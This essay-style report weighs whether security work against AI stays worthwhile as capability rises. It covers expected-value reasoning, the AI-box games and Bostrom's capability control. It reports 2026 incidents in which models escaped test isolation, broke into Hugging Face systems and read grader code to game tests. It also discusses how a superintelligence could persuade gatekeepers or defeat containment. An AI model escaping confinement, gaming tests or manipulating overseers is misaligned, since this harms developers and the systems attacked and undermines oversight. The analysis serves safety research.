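# Whether to give up security work once an AI system becomes highly capable

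## The question and the kinds of security work it concerns

Security work, broadly defined, is any effort to stop an adversary from doing deliberate harm. Here the adversary is an AI system or the people using one. Researchers who worry that an AI might act against its makers disagree about how long such work stays worth doing. Some hold that it should continue as long as it could help even a little. Others think it becomes futile once the AI is capable enough. Still others think that a few defences hold at any level of capability, or that the people doing the work would achieve more on other problems. The answer affects practical decisions, such as which safety research to publish and how much to spend on isolating a model while its developers test it.

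### The exchange of 2022

An early, compact version of the dispute took place on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In September 2022 an independent researcher writing as porby posted *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and porby worried that some of it also shows how to build more powerful AI. In one of the post's hypothetical cases, a lone researcher stumbles on a training technique that does remarkably well on safety benchmarks and also makes models learn much faster. Telling the right people might help, but telling the wrong ones would speed up what the researcher fears. So porby proposed a central hub where anyone could easily submit work but only a few people could read it, with access permissions and confidentiality contracts.

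The readers porby wanted to keep out were people. A commenter then offered a different reason for building the hub. In the worst case, the commenter argued, developers will train a future AI on the whole internet, including every public discussion of security research and of the tools for inspecting a model's inner workings. The training data, meaning the text and other material from which a model learns, would then contain the defenders' own plans, and the AI could use them to hack or deceive the researchers. Secrecy would buy more attempts at correcting the AI before it escaped. (Peter S. Park has made the same argument at length in posts of his own.)

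porby agreed with part of this. Keeping worrying material out of the text that developers scrape from the web costs little, and porby thought it worth doing. But porby would not sacrifice much usability for anything beyond standard precautions, because the extra effort would be directed at an AI that met three conditions at once:

1. It can already misuse the research if it sees it.
2. It can already trick or hack its way to the research.
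3. It is somehow not already "massively lethal" without the research.

The extra secrecy helps only if all of these conditions hold. An AI that cannot use the research gains nothing by reading it, one that cannot get past ordinary precautions never reads it, and one that is lethal without the research does not need it. The extra precautions would also have to stop the AI where the ordinary ones failed, a condition porby left unstated. Elaborate secrecy therefore matters only against systems within a certain range of capability, and the word "somehow" suggests that porby thought this range was narrow.

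That is a good argument against elaborate secrecy. It is not obviously an argument against security in general, and porby did not present it as one. It applies to secrecy-dependent defences, which lose some or all of their value when the attacker knows of them. Many defences do not depend on secrecy in this way. For example, a well-chosen password protects an account even from someone who knows how the login system works.

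The commenter nevertheless addressed the general question of whether to give up on security once AI becomes highly capable, replying that nobody should give up as long as preparation could "non-negligibly" raise the chance of escaping doom, even by a small amount. The commenter justified this in one sentence by appealing to maximising expected utility, which means weighing each outcome by its probability.

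The two were not quite disagreeing, because porby was asking how much convenience to trade for one kind of protection, while the commenter was answering a question about all kinds. A reader could accept both positions, since porby's three conditions are a reason to think that elaborate secrecy would raise the chance of survival only negligibly. Much depends on the word "non-negligibly", and the commenter did not say how large an increase would count.

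The hub never went ahead. porby later reported having asked about a dozen people in the field, who thought it might be useful if it caught on, but it did not solve a problem any of them was having. There were "zero enthusiastic takers" for the job of coordinating across access boundaries. Running the hub would have meant paying trusted, well-informed people to manage permissions when they could have been doing research. Even a small gain in safety takes time from other work in this way, and the commenter's rule, as stated, does not account for that.

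### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Giving up on security" can mean at least three different things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Stopping security work now, on the grounds that a future AI will win anyway, would give up protection against everything that comes before that AI, including human thieves and weaker AI systems. Even if some eventual system is unbeatable, stopping today is justified only if nothing defenders do in the meantime affects the outcome, or if the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

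A different proposal, which matches the commenter's own wording, is to continue security work for now and stop once such an AI exists. Defenders would then face the strongest adversary, so the case for continuing has to rest on some limit to what that AI can do, or on the other adversaries that remain. The proposal also requires somebody to know that such an AI exists, and an AI acting against its makers would have reason to hide its capabilities.

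The final question is whether to drop a particular defence that attackers can already get past. Security engineers face this decision all the time, and it need not come from despair. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch would not remove them. Both companies brought forward their move to newer standards, which rest on different mathematics, from several years out to the first half of 2027, and neither concluded that encryption was finished. This case is fairly easy because a replacement was ready. The decision would be harder if a beaten defence had no replacement.

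The same person can give different answers to these questions. An engineer may be certain that no test environment will contain the most powerful AI anyone ever builds, and still spend tomorrow repairing one because the model inside it will be weaker than that.

### Describing the attacker

Engineers judge a defence against a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the 2022 exchange, the same hub looked like a sensible convenience under one threat model and crucial infrastructure under another. porby had in mind people at organisations racing to build more capable AI, and dismissed the danger that someone might kidnap a person with access, since hiring a senior researcher away from such an organisation would be far easier. The commenter had in mind an AI that had read everything public.

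A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, whether or not it has malice or a long-term plan. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during security tests in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, another AI company. Whether this was misalignment is less clear. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that sceptics point out the systems were working toward goals humans had set. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, told her that the systems did what their training had taught them and that the isolation was "extremely lax". OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to the models trying to cheat on the tests by looking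 up solutions. These accounts are compatible, since humans set the task but did not intend the means. A system's goal still matters to a defender, because a system looking for test answers may not go after the same targets, or try as hard to hide, as one trying to stay out of human control permanently.

"Highly capable" is a much looser term than "superintelligence", which means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. A system could be better than its guards at breaking out of a computer network and still fall well short of superintelligence. Even if security is hopeless against a superintelligence, it may not be hopeless against such a system.

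By December 2026, some of what the 2022 commenter imagined had happened. Unreleased models had exposed flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on, and OpenAI said that, without sufficient safeguards, its models could find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July researchers using Claude Mythos Preview also found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

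People who accept all this still draw different conclusions. Ortutay cites a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could take over the internet within six to twelve months. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) cites security experts who take the opposite view and think established controls and policy choices can largely contain the danger.

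Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It matters particularly to porby's argument. If AI improves slowly, systems may spend years at a stage where they could exploit published defences but could not yet win without them, so precautions aimed at that stage would have time to help. If takeoff lasted only a few days, AI would pass that stage almost as soon as the precautions were in use.

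### Five kinds of security work

One kind of security work protects model weights and the laboratory's own computers. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model without the safeguards the developer applies when running it on its own machines. Such a theft is unusually hard to undo because the developer cannot recall the copy. The attacker may be a rival, a government or the AI itself. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and began to tighten access to weights more generally.

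Confinement means keeping an AI inside a computing environment with limited access to the outside. The usual tool is a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the AI's actions should not affect anything outside it. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) describes a security industry that is looking beyond traditional sandboxes as incidents accumulate, though its leaders still want a form of containment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for systems whose behaviour people can observe and whose limits they can test. OpenAI is rebuilding its isolation in layers, so that an attacker who breaks one component must still get through others to reach the internet.

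Another kind of security work is keeping plans and tests secret, which is why the 2022 commenter wanted porby's hub. The July incident included a small instance of what the commenter feared. After reaching the internet, some of the agents read the published paper and code for the test they were taking and used them to work out how it would be graded. What they learned was wrong, because OpenAI was running a different version of the grader. Many went on attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a requirement that nobody was checking, which prolonged the harm without raising their scores. Defenders can also keep secrets from attackers in general. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are withholding the methods they used to find the cryptographic flaws.

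Hardening makes other people's systems, such as software, power grids, hospitals or biological laboratories, harder to attack or misuse, whoever the attacker is. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* says hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet are at risk, and urges defenders to use AI to repair weaknesses that have piled up for years. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, notes that AI agents can overwhelm the internet's defences just by applying the methods humans already use, only faster. Hardening would be needed even if no AI escaped from the company that built it, because anyone can download the many open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, and confinement at the leading companies does not affect those.

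The remaining kind is response after an escape, which means noticing that an AI is loose, cutting off its access, repairing the damage and warning others. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency) listed ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue AI agents. Companies also have their own rules. OpenAI staff who receive one of the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

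Some preparation for an AI catastrophe falls outside the security work this report concerns. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of such an event, most likely a cyberattack that shuts down banking, internet access or even power and water. Curi writes that many leading researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, although OpenAI told her it does not treat its scenarios that way. The planning she describes consists mainly of educating members of Congress before they write the laws, which may be prudent but would not restore any of those services. A bill requiring a kill switch on advanced AI comes closer to security work. It has support from both parties and some of the industry, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

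## The case for continuing while security could help at all

The commenter who argued in 2022 that nobody should give up on security had one reason: people should always maximise expected utility, even if they are probably doomed. Spelled out, that reason gives a rule. Security work is worth doing when

(rise in the probability of avoiding catastrophe) × (value at stake) > cost

The value at stake is how much better it would be to avoid the catastrophe than to suffer it. What people give up to do the security work is measured in the same units.

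The rule follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance of survival without the work, V the value at stake, d the increase in p that the work brings, and c the value given up to do the work. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of the future is pV without the work and (p + d)V − c with it. The work therefore adds dV − c, which doesn't depend on the initial chance of survival as long as d stays the same.

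### An example with numbers

Suppose a security programme costs $1 billion and raises the chance of human survival by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, it saves 8 million lives in expectation. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that vitamin A supplements in poor countries save a life for about $3,500. At that price, spending the $1 billion on supplements instead would save about 286,000 people, if the charities could absorb so much money without becoming less effective. The security programme would save about 28 times as many in expectation, and it would match the supplements if it raised the chance of survival by about 1 in 28,000.

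The case for continuing the programme is equally strong whether it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 1.1% or from 90% to 90.1%. Across a thousand copies of the world, 11 would survive instead of 10 in the first case, and 901 instead of 900 in the second. Either way, one more world survives, and its people gain just as much even if most of the other worlds perish.

The 0.1 points here are only an illustration, and real estimates are scarce. A summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, gives Kosonen's conservative estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If only people now alive count, that would save 80,000 lives on average, fewer than the vitamin supplements would. If future people count too, it could save far more than the supplements. Tarsney considers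 the possibility of ten billion lives per century for the next billion years, which makes 10^17 lives, and 1 in 100,000 of those is a trillion. So a person can accept the rule and still reject a particular programme, depending on whose lives they count.

### When being nearly doomed shrinks the gain

The calculation treats the rise in probability as fixed, but it may depend on how bad things already are. A reader raised this in 2022 against Peter S. Park, who wanted researchers to keep their safety plans off the internet. Such secrecy is expensive, the reader objected, and where humanity is already fairly doomed it only multiplies the chance of success "from epsilon to 1.1 times epsilon". (Epsilon is the mathematician's usual name for a very small quantity.)

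If the chance of survival were 50%, multiplying it by 1.1 would add 5 percentage points, or 400 million of the people now alive in expectation. If the chance were 0.1%, the same multiplier would add 0.01 percentage points, or 800,000 people, which is 500 times fewer.

That is a weakness in the case for continuing, though 800,000 lives are still worth more than the $1 billion in the example. With a multiplier of 1.1, the programme would stop being worth its cost only if the chance of survival were below about 1 in 2,800. Park disputed the starting point, not the arithmetic. He expected developers to try one alignment plan after another, and AI to improve slowly enough for secrecy to decide the outcome.

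It is also not obvious that security multiplies the chance of survival, though it does when survival needs several things to go right at once. Suppose humanity survives only if researchers find a working alignment method and nobody steals the model before they apply it. Raising the chance of preventing theft from 50% to 55% then multiplies the chance of survival by 1.1, however likely researchers are to find a method, but if alignment is hopeless, the absolute gain is close to zero.

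But some security work is meant for cases where alignment has failed. Suppose that better confinement prevents catastrophe in one of every hundred futures where it would otherwise occur. That adds half a percentage point to a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but almost a full point to a 0.1% chance, because there are more failures to prevent. A pessimist therefore has more reason to do this work than an optimist. The objection to Park applies much more strongly to secrecy that protects an alignment plan than to an attempt to stop a misaligned AI.

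Pessimism can also reduce the value at stake. Tarsney reports that critics who doubt the enormous estimates of future lives object that people who survive this century may still die out in the next. If every century carried a 50% risk of extinction, the survivors of this one could expect to get through one more on average, compared with 99 if the risk were 1%. Someone who thinks humanity handles every new danger badly should not also assume that surviving AI would secure a billion years.

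### Scoring effort in log-odds

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, published a LessWrong post usually called "Death with Dignity". He thought survival so unlikely that doubling the chance would, when rounded, only take it "from 0% to 0%", and that few people can stay motivated by so small a change. So he suggested that they aim to help humanity die with more dignity, which he defined as a gain in humanity's log-odds of survival.

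The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to the log-odds. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
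|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.11% | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 0.20 |
| 90% to 90.1% | 0.1 | 0.011 |

On this scale, the two gains from the objection to Park differ by a factor of about two, compared with a factor of 500 in percentage points. The scale also gives different weights to gains that the expected-value rule treats as equal. For example, a rise of 0.1 percentage points counts nearly nine times as much from 1% as from 90%.

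Despite its title, Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" argues against giving up. He answers the question of whether dignity means abandoning a hopeless battle by asking how that would increase the log-odds of survival. Because he scores dignity by improvement in those odds, even someone who expects to lose has a reason to patch one more system.

One of his readers pointed out a flaw in using log-odds to measure value. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5% chance of survival. Another depends on a coin toss and gives 1% on heads and 0.1% on tails. The coin-toss plan is better, since its overall chance is 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of about 0.32%, so a person who maximised average log-odds would pick the worse plan. The same person might also avoid learning useful facts, because the answers could spread the odds further apart.

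In his reply, Yudkowsky gave up log-odds as the final goal. He wrote that in the long run "you play for absolute probabilities", and that people pursue log-odds only in the short run, while the chance of survival is still tiny. He compared this to a gambler who stakes a fraction of their money on each bet because they expect more bets to come.

Measuring progress by doublings of the odds makes sense if many people's contributions build on each other. If the chance of survival starts at 0.1% and the odds double ten times, the first doubling adds only 0.1 percentage points. The tenth adds nearly 17, taking the chance from about 34% to about 51%, but it depends on the nine before it. Someone who judged each doubling alone might never begin. However, if nobody supplies the other nine, the first is worth only 0.1 points, even though it doubled the odds.

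Yudkowsky's conduct fits this reading. He says he fought hardest when survival looked to be around 50% likely, and that he now tries a little less hard. If he ultimately cared about log-odds, the same gain in log-odds would have mattered equally at both times. It mattered more around 50% because it raised the probability of survival most there. Thinking in log-odds can keep people working and help them see when small contributions add up, but the expected-value rule is the better guide to whether a piece of security work is worth the resources it takes.

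### Playing for the scenarios that can still be won

Yudkowsky's slogan put off even some people who agreed with his advice. Later that month Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted for the sake of argument that survival was unlikely and that people should maximise its log-odds. But the phrase "dying with dignity" reminded him of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind usually loses by trying to limit the damage, and does better to work out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game and plan for drawing one.

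Ladish thought this was the same strategy with a different mindset. He offered only thin evidence that the mindset matters, citing his own reaction and one leading alignment researcher who told him that Yudkowsky's constant pessimism had hurt their motivation. He admitted he did not know how large the effect was. A reader defended Yudkowsky's wording, arguing that people may sense which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to offer a 0% chance of survival.

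Suppose there is an 80% chance that a future AI will be beyond any defence and a 20% chance that it will not. Security work makes no difference in the first case, so all its value lies in the second, and defenders should design their programme for an AI they could beat. If the programme raises the chance of survival in that case from 40% to 42%, it raises the overall chance by 0.4 percentage points.

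Uncertainty about the base chance of survival works the same way. Someone might be 95% sure that the chance is 0.1% but allow a 5% chance that it is 50%. For them, a relative gain of 10% adds about 0.26 percentage points on average, which is 26 times what it would add if the 0.1% figure were certain. The objection to Park therefore has its full force only for people who are almost certain that the chance of survival is tiny.

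Yudkowsky warned against a similar-looking mistake, in which people decide that they are dead anyway if an unpleasant fact is true, plan as though it were false, and then do the same with the next unpleasant fact. If they make five such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of about 0.03%. The calculations above avoid this mistake because they keep the 20% and the 5% in the sum instead of assuming that the AI is beatable.

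Ladish's readers also objected that nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, whereas card players know what is in their deck. They argued that someone who pursues the only way they can think of may ruin others they never noticed, and that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish conceded that he knew of no outs himself and was working on things that an out might require. This objection mostly doesn't apply to ordinary security work, because repairing software or isolating a test machine seldom ruins anyone else's plan.

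### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

An awkward consequence of the expected-value rule is that work can pass however little it raises the probability, as long as the value at stake is large enough. With the 10^17 future lives in the earlier example, a measure with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would save 100,000 lives in expectation. At $3,500 a life, the rule would justify spending $350 million on it.

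Philosophers illustrate this problem with a case called Pascal's mugging. In Kosonen's version, from *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a stranger asks for a little money and promises in return to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension. The victim does not believe the stranger but cannot put the probability at zero. If the probability is one in a quadrillion, the offer's expected value is a thousand happy days. If the victim is more sceptical, the stranger can promise more. A vendor of worthless security software could make the same argument by pointing to how much value the future could hold.

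Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, they will very likely and needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". It is hard to decide where to set the threshold, and Kosonen lists some proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks the threshold can reasonably vary from person to person.

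These thresholds have very different implications for security work. Buffon's is 0.01 percentage points, exactly what a 10% relative gain adds to a 0.1% chance of survival. Kosonen's estimate for $1 billion of AI safety work would fall below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's. Even the one-in-a-trillion measure would count under Monton's. So someone can agree with Monton about muggers and still have no reason to drop any security work that people seriously propose.

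Others think the mugging is less absurd than it looks. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defends fanaticism, the claim that any sure benefit is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently greater one. Expected value theory implies this when value has no upper limit, but he argues for it from weaker assumptions. He concedes that the claim is counterintuitive, but replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

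One argument on his side builds on a series of small trades. In a story from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay in an online guide to utilitarianism, the devil visits someone with a year to live. He offers ten happy years with a probability of 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. Next he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999 squared, and so on. Each trade looks excellent because the reward grows tenfold while the chance of getting it falls by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the chance is below one in 10^21. To avoid ending up there, the person must either refuse a trade that looks as good as the others or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

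Barrett answers in *In Defence of Moderation* that reflection strengthens the opposition to fanaticism. He imagines a coin flipped until it lands heads, creating 2 happy lives if it does so on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds one life to the expected total, so that total is infinite, although any actual game creates only finitely many lives. Someone who maximises expected value would have to prefer the coin to any guaranteed finite number of happy lives. Tarsney thinks rationality requires neither full fanaticism nor its complete rejection, and that complete rejection leads to preferences that run in a circle.

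The dispute about security can be addressed without first settling the philosophical debate over Pascal's mugging, because survival, unlike the mugger's prize, is usually not wildly improbable. Security work shifts some probability from catastrophe to survival when both were already real possibilities. According to a summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, efforts to prevent doom in general make small changes to middling probabilities. This argument is much stronger for people who put survival at 50% than for those who put it at 0.1%, because the second group also considers survival rather improbable.

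Kosonen also shows why it can be a mistake to judge each small effort alone. She imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. To put numbers on her case, suppose there are 100,000 systems with a 1 in 20,000 chance each. If the chances are independent, at least one will hit with a probability of more than 99%. But each system's chance is below Buffon's line, so if every operator ignores chances that small, nobody fires and the asteroid hits Earth. Defences against an AI may be less independent, since one clever trick could defeat many of them. Even so, any threshold should be applied to the defenders' combined chance of success.

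### What "non-negligibly" adds

The 2022 commenter's test, whether preparation could "non-negligibly" help, differs from maximising expected utility. A maximiser would act on any probability above zero if the future at stake were big enough. If "non-negligibly" sets a minimum probability, the commenter can reject the mugger and the vendor of worthless software, but is no longer maximising expected utility when the probability is below that minimum.

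Perhaps the commenter only meant that the gain must not be negligible compared with what one gives up for it. This reading would make the two sentences consistent, but it would repeat the rule and not answer the mugging objection.

A floor seems the better choice for a practical reason, whoever is right about fanaticism. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-trillion benefit from a defence or tell it apart from a one-in-a-trillion harm. The defence might make its owners complacent or introduce a new flaw, and either would easily outweigh so small a benefit. There is at least some hope of finding evidence of a 0.1-point gain, for example by testing whether the defence stops existing AI systems.

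The floor should apply to a whole programme of work, for the reason the asteroid case shows, and it need not be very high. An engineer who fixes one flaw will almost certainly not save the world by doing so, but that is no reason to leave the flaw alone. Good evidence that the whole effort changes nothing would justify stopping, so someone who considers security futile against a superintelligence can accept the entire calculation and enter zero for the gain.

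## The case that security is futile above some level of capability

People who see no gain from security work on a highly capable AI usually think that defenders can hold off an attacker of roughly their own ability, but that a sufficiently intelligent one will get through anything they build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided the ways of making a superintelligence safe into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Most security work against an AI is capability control, and Bostrom doubted that capability control would hold for long.

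### Bostrom's genie

*Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, describes methods of capability control. Developers can box the AI by minimizing its contact with the outside world. They can stunt it by limiting its abilities or the information it gets, or set tripwires, which are hidden tests that shut it down if it crosses some boundary. They can also arrange its situation so that cooperating serves its own goals. Bostrom saw problems with these methods. An AI has to interact with the world to be useful, so no useful AI can be completely isolated. A strong AI may infer a lot from very little information, and one that is stunted enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful.

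The weak point is usually a person. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quotes him as expecting attempts to confine a superintelligence to fail because "human beings are not secure systems", least of all against a superintelligent "schemer and persuader".

Some critics thought Bostrom was overlooking the obvious remedy of switching the AI off. Brian Clegg, whose review the reading group's guide quotes, wanted more thought about ways to cut the power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Bostrom answers that the AI would have thought of that too, since people anticipate threats and plan around them, and he expects a superintelligence to be much better at it. He does not trust observations of good behaviour either, because an AI that knew its operators could cut the power might behave perfectly until they no longer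 could.

According to Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he still thought limits could be useful in the early stages of development, but that nobody should expect to keep the genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". In a talk that year, he said the lasting solution is an AI that shares human values and so remains safe after it escapes. Even perfect confinement would not stop another developer from building an unconfined AI.

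### The AI-box games

People can test the claim about persuasion, at least crudely. In 2002 Yudkowsky began playing a game with people who said they couldn't imagine anything an AI might say to make them release it. He played the AI and the other person played its gatekeeper, over a private text chat that lasted at least two hours. He offered to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for holding out, but both gatekeepers let him out.

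Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The player in the AI's role may use any argument, honest or not, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Neither player may reveal what they said. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because a sceptic who read the winning argument would say that it wouldn't have worked on them.

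He did less well in three later games, which he describes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* He played them after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. Another player, Tuxedage, reports in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* playing two more games after a victory to find out whether it had been skill or luck, and losing both.

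The one gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the high-stakes games later wrote that he had deliberately disregarded the money, and that he didn't think Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. It is hard to say whether his account supports or weakens the case for futility, because a real gatekeeper would have the strongest possible motive to refuse, but a real AI could offer real rewards. The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky still supported boxing, which he thought required few resources and was most likely to work on systems only modestly beyond human ability.

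Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that seems right. They show that persuasion can work, since a human playing the AI talked his way out in three of five trials. They don't show how often a superintelligence would succeed against a well-run laboratory. The format gives one person sole authority to release the AI and forbids that person to walk away. A laboratory could require several people to agree, or ensure that nobody who talks to the AI can release it.

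### Refusing the contest

Yudkowsky's broader argument would survive even if every gatekeeper were incorruptible. *AI safety mindset*, a guide by him and others, contrasts security with ordinary engineering. Someone who builds a bridge needs to find one design that stands up. Someone who builds a secure system needs a design that defeats every attack the adversary can think of:

- Bridge: there is a design x such that x stands.
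- Security: there is a design x such that, for every attack y available to the adversary, x withstands y.

A more intelligent adversary can think of more attacks, so the second condition gets harder to meet as the adversary improves. The defenders have to choose x in advance, using only their own intelligence.

The guide illustrates this with a story about an engineer who guards a password. He proves mathematically that his program can only ever answer yes or no, inspects every transistor on the chip, and locks the machine in a fortress with twelve keys. A cryptographer tells him that the password will probably be easy to extract, because the program takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. His proof didn't cover the timing of the replies. Professionals know to close this gap because other humans found it, but they can't close gaps that no human has thought of.

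The guide says that defenders can, with enormous effort, force a major government to send burglars instead of breaking in over the internet. If the difference in intelligence is more like that between a mouse and a human, it calls security "unobtainable" and says that anyone who did obtain it would find it very hard to know that they had. It therefore advises avoiding such an adversary in the first place, with an AI that does not want to hurt anyone as the first line of defence. Putting that AI in an explosive-laced concrete bunker may or may not be a sensible extra precaution. People who think this way sometimes compare the bunker to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though they do not intend the reactor to melt down.

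Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would win against humans, though they don't claim to know how, just as a weak chess player can predict losing to a far stronger opponent without being able to predict the moves. Since they also think nobody knows how to align such a system, they conclude that nobody should build one, and they call for an international halt.

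These people all want the effort to go into making the AI safe to begin with, or into preventing anyone from building it.

Defenders cannot list every attack, so they could never be sure of holding out, but this does not show that they would lose. A superintelligence would probably find attacks that humans missed, but a sufficiently simple system might have none to find, and some things may be physically impossible for any attacker. This matters a great deal for the expected-value rule, because a defence with an unknown chance of holding should not be counted as having no chance.

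### Why almost secure may not be secure enough

In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, a computer scientist who works on programming tools asked how much the risk from AI would fall if engineers removed nearly all the vulnerabilities from important software, including most old software.

The most thorough answer came from someone who had worked full-time in computer security for about 25 years. He thought defenders would have to get very close to perfection before they gained much. His reasons apply even if the AI is only "weakly superhuman" rather than godlike.

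Because the AI can choose its targets, it will attack the insecure machines even if most are secure. The weakest defence on a machine useful to the AI therefore matters more than the average defence. Defenders would also have to finish hardening everything before the AI arrived.

The computer scientist replied that modern systems have defence in depth, so breaking one part no longer gives an attacker everything. The security engineer answered that the phrase has two meanings. Sometimes it means barriers that slow an attacker down so that defenders have time to notice and respond. These work when the attacker needs days to get past each one, but fail when the attacker moves faster than people can react. It can also mean redundancy, where each of several mechanisms is supposed to stop the attacker completely. Redundancy works only if at least one mechanism has no flaws the attacker can find,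 and an AI that is very good at finding flaws may find one in each. Many supposedly separate protections also rely on the same few underlying components, so finding one flaw in those components defeats them all.

He pointed out that skilled human testers hired to break into an organisation already reach whatever goal it sets them almost always, if they have reasonable time and no restrictions on their methods. Most organisations are protected because attackers go after easier targets and have limited time, expertise and motivation, but an AI might have plenty of all three.

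Another commenter said the software industry had made huge, expensive progress on security and expected more, but argued that it would still miss the range of AI capability that matters. In the commenter's view, a godlike superintelligence would win anyway, and an AI as good at breaking into systems as the rest of humanity combined would defeat any defence that people could realistically deploy widely. An AI that can't reach that level without human help, on the other hand, probably isn't lethal. This is close to porby's argument about secrecy, applied to security in general, and it also depends on security being useful only in a narrow range of capability.

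Several people disagreed that security becomes futile above some level of capability. One asked readers to imagine an AI that surpasses humans at language and code but lags behind in robotics. It would be a superb hacker, and secure computers would take away its main advantage. It could try to catch up in the physical world, but that requires experiments, which take time however intelligent the experimenter is. AI companies have built this sort of uneven system. By 2026 their models were finding flaws in cryptography, which is little evidence of skill with machinery.

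A commenter who had written about containing AI agreed that nobody was close to making the whole internet safe against a superintelligence. He proposed two narrower cases in which security could still matter:

1. The leading laboratory comes close to a dangerous system and pauses to work on alignment, but someone steals the code and runs the unfinished AI.
2. A prototype that is still below human level breaks out of a test environment, where its developers would otherwise have detected its misalignment.

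In both cases the defenders face something much weaker than a superintelligence, and, as he said, security only buys time for something else. More generally, as another reply noted, any hope of containing a misaligned AI requires vastly better security, though that alone is not enough.

Even the security engineer said that he wasn't telling anyone to give up and that better security "sure can't hurt". His argument is strongest against trying to harden everything, and much weaker against hardening one laboratory, where the attacker can't look for an easier target, at least until it escapes.

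One of his premises is also out of date. He dismissed automated defence because a defender as clever as a human, but faster, would itself have to be that kind of AI, and so wouldn't be available until after people needed it. But companies have their strongest models before anyone else does, and OpenAI now urges defenders to use AI to repair software. This raises the question of whether defenders can trust that AI.

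### Setting one superintelligence to guard another

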